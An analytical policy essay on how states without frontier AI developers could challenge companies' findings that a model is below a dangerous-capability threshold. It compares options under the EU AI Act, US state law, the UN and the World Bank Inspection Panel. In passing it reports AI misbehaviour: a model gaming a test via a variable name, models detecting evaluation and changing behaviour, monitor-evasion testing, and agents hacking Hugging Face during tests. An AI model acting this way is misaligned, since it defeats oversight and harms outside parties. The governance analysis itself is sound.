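# Complaint and inspection procedures for states contesting AI threshold findings

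## Findings that a model is below a danger line, and who makes them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers test these models, usually before release, for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Most developers have also set capability thresholds, which are written statements of how much of each ability they regard as dangerous. If a model reaches a threshold, its developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. A below-threshold finding is a formal conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold, and the determining body is the company or authority that draws that conclusion.

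Wrongly finding that a model is below a danger line lets it be used with weaker protection than its abilities call for, and the harm may occur far from the developer's country. States that host no frontier AI developer (non-developer states), rich or poor, carry part of this risk and have almost no formal way to challenge a finding. Procedures exist for comparable disputes in other fields. People who say a World Bank project has harmed them can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, and governments can argue at the World Trade Organization over whether science supports a food safety rule. A procedure for AI could borrow from both, but it would have the unusual task of reviewing a private company's conclusion about what a piece of software cannot do.

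### What a capability threshold is

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, defines the danger line as a capability that matters to some threat scenario and may pose unacceptable risk to society if nobody mitigates it. Developers could instead draw the line at, for instance, an amount of computing power or a probability of disaster. They mostly prefer capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to the danger than computing power.

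Aviation regulators use probabilities, such as the US standard of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened, records doubts that AI could have such numbers soon, because the systems keep changing, serve many purposes and have a short record of accidents. AI thresholds are therefore mostly written as descriptions rather than probabilities.

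Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers systems that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop novel weapons of that kind. The top cyberattack threshold in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a model that can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many critical systems hardened against attack. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also meets this threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

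OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Below-threshold findings depend heavily on how words like "significantly" and "many" are interpreted. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use judgment about what counts as significant help. A state could therefore accept every test score in such a finding and still dispute the conclusion.

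*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve companies with published policies, nine of which use capability thresholds. It also quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. In effect, each signatory finds that its model is below some threshold.

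### How a company arrives at the finding

The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and judged it Critical in cybersecurity. The card also reports that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology and below the High threshold in self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The biology finding shows the steps most clearly.

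OpenAI starts by describing a threat, which at the Critical level is either an expert who uses the model to develop a highly dangerous new agent or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle without a human. It then looks for what stops people from doing this today. The bottlenecks it names include having the creative idea and designing the pathogen. All four tests behind the finding concern design, so they would give little reassurance to a state that worried more about ideas or automated laboratories.

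OpenAI uses harmless stand-in tests because it would be irresponsible to ask a model for a pandemic virus and then build it to see whether it works. In these tests, the model predicts the results of experiments that other scientists have already done. Three of the four tests rely on unpublished data, so that Astra could not have read the answers.

| Test | What the model predicts | OpenAI's line | Astra's best score |
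|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | How well altered shells of a virus will package | 0.600 (rank correlation) | 0.528 |
| SHP2 | How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 (R²) | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which bat coronavirus proteins get into cells through which mammals' receptors | 0.75 (composite score) | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and plasmids evolve together | 9.40 (error, lower is better) | 12.58 |

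A low score means little unless the testers drew out everything the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. OpenAI tried different prompts and supporting software, and on most of these tests it also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra that does not refuse dangerous requests. The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses the line. One test for the lower, High level has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and its line is 80%. Astra originally scored 63.33% over all 60 questions, but its score rose above the line, to 90.00%, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Even with these precautions, OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

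The next step is to compare the results with the line, which is less firm than the table suggests. OpenAI calls its lines indicative and admits that three of the four were difficult to set. Those three rest partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra crossed none of the four, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. Astra crossed three of the four lines on the High tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It is unclear what one crossing out of four would have meant. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear which combination of evidence is decisive.

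Companies approve these findings internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and senior leadership decides whether those safeguards are sufficient for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedure, not the substance of the assessment.

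Anthropic promises a full outside review of a risk report's substance only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly found that the model had not, the review most likely to catch the mistake would not be required unless the Trust asked for one.

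The last step is to publish the finding, usually in a system card, a public document on a model's tests and safeguards. Astra's card came out on the day of release, so most outside readers first saw the finding when the model was already in use. OpenAI withholds a fuller safeguards report because some details would help attackers. Anthropic may redact its risk reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, though it discloses that each redaction exists.

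Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, after Astra came near the Critical cyber level. OpenAI also retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical biology in the Astra card. It had good reason to retire at least one of them, because some versions of the model had worked out from a variable name that each question had a single right answer. A state contesting a finding would still need to specify which threshold and which tests it was contesting.

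### "We showed it is below" and "we found no sign that it is above"

One success may be enough to show that a model is above a danger line, but showing that it is below the line also requires the premise that the tests would have brought out the ability if the model had it. Without that premise, the testers can only report that they found no sign of the ability.

On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level, a finding that placed the model neither above nor below the line. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was above the line. A perfect score on a public benchmark had not settled the question, because Astra's training data might have included the flaws being tested. In one task, Astra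 failed to break in using the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Its experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and an operating system, supervising without giving hints. Astra broke an incompletely protected build of the browser after 29 hours and the official release after another 12.

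The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold concerns attacks on hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone could have supported a reasonable finding that Astra was below it. OpenAI's own experiments, which used up to 64 AI subagents on each target, contradicted that finding. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently, but the reliability of a negative result still depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get a positive one.

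The biological finding seems closer to finding no sign that Astra crosses the line than to showing that it falls below it, though the support is decent. OpenAI argues that predicting changes to one well-studied protein is a narrower task than open-ended design, so a model that does badly at it probably lacks the more dangerous skill. That is reasonable, and Astra fell well short of the line on three of the four tests. But the lines are preliminary, and some outside evidence suggests greater capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, recorded its highest score so far on a virology test and the first answer to earn full marks on a task about evading biosecurity screening, although its reviewers were unsure that the answer would work in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also raises the worry that some frontier models detect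 that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

In the self-improvement category, Astra did well at tuning the training of a small language model, but OpenAI noted that this did not demonstrate an ability to run training at frontier scale. Failing an easy stand-in test suggests that a model lacks the harder skill, while passing it proves little. Both inferences are sound, but together they mean that easy stand-ins mostly produce findings that a model is below the danger line, unless the determining body commits beforehand to what a pass would mean. OpenAI's indicative lines are a loose commitment of this kind.

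### Who takes part and who does not

In all these cases the company makes the finding, and everyone else supplies evidence or advice. SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra at OpenAI's invitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning. The institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall. The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

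Host governments also get information from developers early. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So even the US government was relying on the company's goodwill. California and the EU have some legal authority over developers, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how it meets their rules.

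Non-developer states have no regular role in making these findings, even though the decision is partly about values. The experts in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* agreed that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and they wanted governments, civil society and the public involved. Rost borrows a stricter test from political theory, under which the people a decision affects must be able in practice to challenge, review and override it. If the Kenyan or Australian government doubts a company's finding on biological risk, it can write to the company but cannot compel a reply.

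During a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. The incident shows that a developer's mistakes can harm someone who had no part in its decisions, though it did not involve a disputed threshold finding and is not evidence that any such finding was wrong. A mistaken finding that a model is below a threshold could stay hidden for longer than a break-in, because the company holds the evidence behind the finding, while a break-in leaves traces on the victim's own machines.

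### The September 2026 Call

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for tighter control of frontier models in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia, Germany, Canada, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Most are non-developer states, though Canada and the Emirates are arguable cases because Canada's Cohere and the Emirates' G42 have published frontier safety policies. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when the text came out, but it remained open for endorsement. The missing American and Chinese signatures matter most, because the companies whose findings other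 states would want to contest are largely from those two countries.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

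That last phrase provides for a crossed line, but the Call does not address a disputed finding that no line was crossed. Currently, the company usually announces a crossing, so a mistaken below-threshold finding would not prompt any talks. The second request would help a non-developer state form its own view of a model, but would not give it a forum for raising a disagreement. "Enable verification" may allow for such challenges, since an institution with that power could check negative findings as well as positive ones, but the signatories did not say who could ask it to do so.

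## Choosing what to contest and where a complaint can go today

A state that wants to challenge a below-threshold finding must first decide what it thinks went wrong. The determining body may have broken its own testing rules or drawn a conclusion that its evidence does not support, new evidence may have appeared since the finding, or the threshold itself may be too high. Each complaint requires different information and a different kind of reviewer. As of early December 2026, an affected state (a non-developer state that says a finding exposes it to serious harm) has no right to bring any of these complaints before a body that could overturn the finding. A few institutions could choose to take up its concerns.

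### Four grounds of complaint

The narrowest complaint is that the determining body did not follow its own protocol. Suppose a company's policy requires it to test a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and the company tests only the version that does. The state would need a record of what the testers did and the text of the policy that applied on the day of the finding, since companies revise their policies often. The policy is usually public, but the company holds most of the testing record. Checking whether a body followed its own rules (compliance review) takes little knowledge of biology or hacking. But proving that a company broke its protocol does not prove that its finding about the model was wrong, and a company that follows a poor protocol can still reach a wrong finding.

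A state may instead accept that the company followed its protocol but argue that the results do not justify the conclusion. For example, a company might give a model two hours to break into each hardened target, see it fail every time, and conclude that it is below the cyber threshold. Astra took 29 hours to break an incompletely protected browser, so repeated two-hour failures would be weak evidence for that conclusion. To argue this well, the state must know the scores, how long the testers tried, which tools the model had, and how the company chose the score that counts as crossing the threshold. This would be a request for scientific review, which examines whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the reviewer would need a lot of information that companies do not publish.

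New evidence can undermine a finding that was sound when the company made it. Suppose researchers in Nairobi connect a released model to new laboratory software, and the model completes a step it failed in the developer's tests six months earlier. The state would need to show that the researchers used the same version of the model, that others can repeat the result, and that the result would have changed the finding. The state needs less from the company for this kind of complaint because it can do much of the work itself. But the public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, so outsiders may struggle to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. A company might concede this complaint more readily than the others, since it would not have to admit a mistake.

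Finally, the state could accept the finding but object to the threshold itself. A company might reserve its strictest safeguards for models that help specialists invent new pathogens, while a country with only one laboratory able to identify an unusual outbreak might want them for any model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen. The state needs little confidential company information to make this objection, because thresholds are mostly public. It does need to show what a model just below the threshold could do, how badly the country would suffer, and what burden a lower threshold would place on everyone else.

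Experts cannot settle that last dispute alone. Suppose they all agree that models just below the line create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. They can check that estimate, but their expertise cannot settle whether faster drug discovery justifies 100 expected deaths a year, or whether one rare catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries. It also cannot settle who should decide when one country earns most of the income and many countries share the risk. If a company states how much risk it accepts, experts can at least check whether its line keeps the risk that low, but most company thresholds include no such figure.

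### The challenge to GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The dispute involved a below-threshold finding about autonomy, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity, though it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with High cyber abilities, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the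 ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

The Midas Project's main complaint was therefore about protocol, and it depended on how to read one passage of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card, which came out with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. That objection seems right whichever reading is better, because it is hard to trust a company that interprets its own rule on the day it needs the rule to be lenient, even if the company is sincere.

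The group also challenged the evidence, arguing that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model can lead a ranking without crossing a particular threshold. But OpenAI's evidence was not strong either. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts.

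OpenAI replied publicly to the accusation. California's Attorney General, who could have acted on it, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or other outcome has become public since. The model stayed on the market during the dispute. A foreign government making the same accusation would probably get more press coverage, but it would have no better way to obtain the test results or force a decision.

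### State law in California and New York

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. As Nolan describes it, the statute requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The frameworks must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Breaking a voluntary protocol can therefore be illegal, and fines could run into millions of dollars.

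This suits a complaint about protocol and might suit one about evidence, if the company's account of its evidence was misleading. It does little for a state that objects to the threshold itself. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summed up the law as requiring a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it, so a company that sets a high threshold and openly keeps to it has complied.

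Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Kenyan government may write to that office, as anyone may, but it has no standing to bring a complaint, and the office need not act on its letter. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. That could help after something has gone wrong, but a disputed test result doesn't count as an incident.

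New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general will again enforce the law, and outsiders will have no right to sue under it.

An affected state's best hope under either law is to persuade an official to take an interest, which is possible. In August 2026, for example, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from other US states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. But these officials answer to their own residents, so an affected state would be asking for a favour.

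### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU has much broader powers over developers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the resulting text.

The Act has its own danger line, which is cruder than the companies' thresholds. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Frontier models are well past that point. Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and reduce systemic risks. To use the Act against a below-threshold finding, someone would have to show that the finding breached these duties or left a systemic risk in place. These are the provisions that might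 help:

| Provision | What it allows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 | Arguing that a model does not belong in the systemic-risk class | The model's provider |
| Article 85 | Complaining to a national authority about a breach of the Act | Any person or legal entity |
| Article 89 | Complaining to the European Commission that a provider broke its duties | Companies that build AI systems on the model ("downstream providers") |
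| Article 90 | Sending the AI Office a formal alert about a model | The EU's scientific panel |
| Article 92 | Evaluating the model directly | The AI Office, a part of the Commission |

Under Article 52, a provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than the computing test implies. If the Commission has designated the model on other grounds, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. No foreign government has a matching right to argue that a model is more dangerous than its provider admits. A provider seeking reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and a procedure for affected states could apply the same test to complaints about new evidence.

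Article 85 looks the most promising because a foreign government might count as a legal entity, but the national authorities that receive these complaints do not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Article 88 reserves that power for the Commission. The Commission's AI Office has its own online form for Article 85 complaints, but according to PPC Land, the form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties that matter here. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers, but only when the authority's own work requires it. A complaint from Kenya could conceivably lead to such a request, though Kenya would have no right to insist on any step in the process.

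The Commission accepts complaints about those duties from downstream providers. According to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint, and the model must be on the EU market. An affected state could encourage a company to complain, but that company would be accusing a supplier it depends on. PPC Land reports that the accused provider can access the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case.

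The scientific panel is a better audience for a technical argument. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority can issue an alert, and that a third of the members can authorise a request for a provider's documents, though the AI Office may refuse the request. At least 80% of the experts must come from the EU and its close European partners, which leaves at most 12 places for experts from other countries. An affected state could send the panel its evidence, and the experts could use it if they found it convincing. But they may not take instructions from anyone, and they do not have to reply.

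An alert must also concern a risk "at Union level" or a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class. A danger mainly to East Africa might therefore not qualify. This limit probably matters less than it seems, because a model that could help start a pandemic or break widely used software would endanger Europe too. The larger problem is that an affected state cannot require anyone to consider whether the condition is met.

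The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92, with or without an alert. It must first consult the AI Board, where EU member states sit, so Finland has a say that Kenya lacks. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the penalty rules described in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The Commission can then ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for failing to comply. These powers would be enough to test a disputed finding, but an affected state has no way to make the Commission use them.

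The AI Office has only just begun to enforce these rules. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. It later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to people quoted in a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

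These cases involve escaped agents, but they have exposed a gap that would also affect disputed findings. The Act exempts research, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover incidents during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right and a company uses a model only internally, the EU might be unable to act on a wrong finding about it until the model is released.

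Even where the Act plainly applies, the EU depends heavily on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter in which three European groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself. Without that capacity, the AI Office could receive a strong complaint about a company's evidence and still have to rely on the company to confirm it.

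### The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Non-developer states belong to the United Nations, whose General Assembly set up two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research, and the Assembly asked it not to prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss AI with companies and civil society, and 170 countries took part in its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

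Any government can raise doubts about a finding at the Dialogue, but nobody there is responsible for deciding whether they are justified. The panel has the expertise to form a view, but it has no mandate to examine a particular company's finding at a state's request and no power to demand test results.

Even the link between the two bodies is weak. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), says that the scientists who study AI's risks have no organised way to exchange views with the diplomats who negotiate over them. It calls for a formal channel before the next Dialogue in May 2027, and for independent testing against agreed thresholds before any release. Such a channel would bring the panel's general evidence to the diplomats, but an affected state would also need a way to refer a specific finding to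 the scientists.

Other UN officials rely on persuasion too. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for "red lines" and independent verification of AI safety, and planned to write to AI companies urging them to reduce risks, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter asked the EU to support it. Such a board might one day hear complaints, but it does not yet exist.

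### Taking the developer's home state to court

An affected state could also direct its complaint at the government of the country where the developer operates. Under international law, states have a general duty to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other states. The classic case is Trail Smelter, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farmland in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not permit such use of its territory when the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice stated a broader principle in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

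This duty requires states to take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, as the Court explained in the Pulp Mills case. It does not require them to guarantee that no harm will occur. Reasonable care includes making suitable rules for private companies and enforcing them, and greater dangers require more care. The 2001 articles on cross-border harm by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and also those with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is the kind of harm capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

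Applied to AI, the argument would be that the United States, for example, fails to take reasonable care if it lets a company approve its own finding without any official check. This is plausible but untested. The Commission's articles concern harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, and most of the clear precedents are about pollution. If a criminal in a third country misused a model to cause harm, the developer's home state would be harder to blame. The United States also said in a 2021 UN discussion of cyber operations that it had not found the state practice needed to make due diligence a general legal obligation. The duty applies before any harm occurs, but the affected state would have to prove a serious risk using evidence that the company holds.

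It would then need a court with authority over the other state. Because states are legally equal, none has to submit to an international court it has not accepted. The Trail Smelter tribunal, for example, existed only because Canada and the United States signed an agreement to arbitrate. At the International Court of Justice, a state can consent by agreeing to send a particular dispute there, by joining a treaty that refers disputes to the Court, or by making a general declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, China has none, and no treaty on frontier AI sends disputes to the Court. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has a declaration, but it excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries such as Kenya and Australia.

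The Court hears cases only between states, so a government cannot sue OpenAI there. The government could try an American court, where foreign governments may sue. But a federal court would require a concrete injury that had already happened or was imminent, and a higher risk of some future attack would be a difficult basis for a claim.

The Court can also give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned, if the General Assembly asks for one. Vanuatu led a campaign for such a request on climate change, and in 2025 the Court advised that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. A group of non-developer states could seek a similar opinion on AI. The opinion would not be binding and would not settle whether a particular model was below a threshold, but it could establish whether the duty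 to prevent harm covers a government that leaves such findings to the companies.

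## Complaining that the rules were not followed: the World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as dams and roads, and its staff must follow written policies on matters such as how to treat people who lose their land. Since the 1990s, people who think staff broke those policies and harmed them have been able to complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, whose three members are independent of the Bank's management. A state that thought an AI company had broken its own testing protocol would have a similar complaint. The Panel has carried out this kind of compliance review for three decades, though events in 2026 exposed a serious weakness in the system around it.

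### Why the Bank created the Panel

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river, which would displace about 100,000 people. A protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, fought the project for years. In 1992 an independent commission appointed by the Bank reported that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. India gave up the rest of the loan the next year.

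The Bank's board, whose Executive Directors represent its member states, set up the Panel in September 1993. In *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (Bretton Woods Project, 2026), Dustin Schäfer credits the Narmada campaign and its allies with winning affected people their first formal, independent way to hold an international financial institution to account. Schäfer adds that the Bank's management and several member states never fully accepted the Panel.

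The villagers on the Narmada were in much the same position as an affected state. Other people had decided how much risk the villagers would bear and held most of the documents. But the villagers' own government had signed the loan, while an affected state usually has no part in an AI company's decision.

### How a request proceeds

The current procedure comes from a resolution that the World Bank (2025) adopted in March 2025 and from the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), issued that November.

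Suppose the Bank finances a road through farmland in western Kenya, and several families believe that its staff approved the road without planning properly for their resettlement. A request for inspection must come from at least two people in the borrowing country who share a concern. A local representative can act for them, but a foreign one can do so only if no suitable local representative is available and the board agrees.

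The families can write in their own language, ask the Panel to keep their names secret, and leave it to the Panel to work out which policy the staff may have broken. They must describe the harm they have suffered or expect, and they must already have raised it with the Bank's staff and found the answer inadequate. They need not wait for the bulldozers, because the Panel accepts requests about projects that the Bank is still considering. The request then goes through these steps:

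| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to register the request | Panel | 15 business days |
| Reply with evidence | Bank management | 21 business days |
| Recommend for or against an investigation | Panel | 21 business days |
| Authorise the investigation | Board | Normally 10 business days |
| Accept or decline mediation | The families and the borrowing government | 30 business days |
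| Mediate, if both sides accept | Dispute Resolution Service | 12 months, or 18 if both sides agree |
| Publish an investigation plan | Panel | 6 weeks |
| Investigate | Panel | About 6 months, as a target |
| Propose an action plan | Bank management | 6 weeks |

Management must reply with evidence that it followed the policies or intends to. If it admits serious failures, it must say whether they were its own fault, the borrower's or both. This puts much of the burden of proof on the side that holds the records, which would suit a dispute over AI tests.

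The Panel then checks that the request meets six technical conditions (it must not concern procurement, for example) and decides whether the matter deserves an investigation. It can turn down an eligible request, perhaps because management has already offered a good remedy.

If the Panel recommends an investigation, the board must authorise it "without making a judgment on the merits" and may discuss only the technical conditions. The directors adopted this rule in 1999, after rejecting or narrowing several of the Panel's early recommendations. They represent both borrowing governments and the rich countries that supply much of the money, and either group may want to avoid an embarrassing investigation. An AI company's directors would feel the same temptation, so an AI procedure would probably need the same rule.

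Before the Panel starts work, the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service offers mediation to the families and the Kenyan government. If they sign an agreement, the case closes, and the Panel does not rule on whether the Bank broke its policies on the points they settled. That is reasonable for a road, since the people who settle are the ones who live beside it, but a model's risks reach many countries. If a company settled with Kenya by paying for better disease surveillance there, Indonesia would be hardly any safer, and nobody would have established whether the company had followed its protocol.

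If there is no agreement, the Panel investigates. It can interview any current or former Bank employee who worked on the project, read all the relevant records and hire outside experts. In an AI case, the equivalent would be access to the full testing record.

The Panel's members also have unusual protection from pressure. They serve a single five-year term, and the board can remove them only for cause. Former Bank staff must wait two years before joining the Panel, and no member may ever work for the World Bank Group afterwards. SecureBio and Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's invitation, have no such protection against pressure to please OpenAI if they want to be invited again.

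The finished report covers each of the families' claims, with a finding on whether the Bank complied and whether any failure caused the harm. The families can read it at the Bank's local office for two consecutive working days before the board considers it. They must sign a confidentiality agreement first and may not copy or photograph anything. The Bank publishes the report within two weeks of the board's meeting. For AI, the most sensitive test results might be kept permanently in a reading room like this, so that a state's experts could check them without helping attackers.

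Management then has to consult the families, agree with the borrowing government on anything that needs its help, and propose an action plan. The board decides whether to approve the plan.

### A request from a single Executive Director

States do not normally complain to the Panel, but one rule comes close to letting them. A single Executive Director can ask for an investigation in "special cases of serious alleged violations", and the whole board can order one at any time. Unlike villagers, a director does not have to show harm to a particular community, though management must still have had a chance to deal with the problem.

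The Bank has 25 directors for its 189 member countries. The United States has one to itself, while Kenya shares one with about twenty other African countries, so the Kenyan government would first have to persuade that director to act. Kenya has this option because member states own the Bank. No foreign government has a seat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, so an AI procedure would have to create the right to complain and decide which states hold it.

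The ordinary rule for villagers would transfer badly because it assumes that harm occurs in the country that borrowed the money, while harm from a frontier model would normally cross borders. Even the Bank has trouble with cross-border harm. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), written by outside experts engaged by the Bank's boards, says that when the Panel recently accepted a transboundary request, management challenged its reading of the rules and the dispute reached the board.

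### What the Panel cannot do

The Panel judges the Bank only against the Bank's own policies and may not advise on whether those policies are good. Its mandate also excludes guidance and good-practice notes, so staff who ignore the Bank's advice on how to do a resettlement survey have not necessarily broken a rule.

The Panel cannot inspect a site without the host government's consent or delay a project while it investigates, though it can warn the board if it finds imminent or irreversible harm. It also cannot start an investigation on its own initiative. In the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*, campaigners describe this as a significant gap. People who fear their government may never file a request, and a state that relied on an American company's cloud services might be just as reluctant to accuse that company.

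The Panel cannot order a remedy or even recommend one. The World Bank Group Task Force points out that the Panel's counterparts at other development banks can recommend one. Management writes the action plan, and the Panel may comment only on how well management consulted the people affected. One requester told the Task Force that the plan in their case had left out what mattered most to them.

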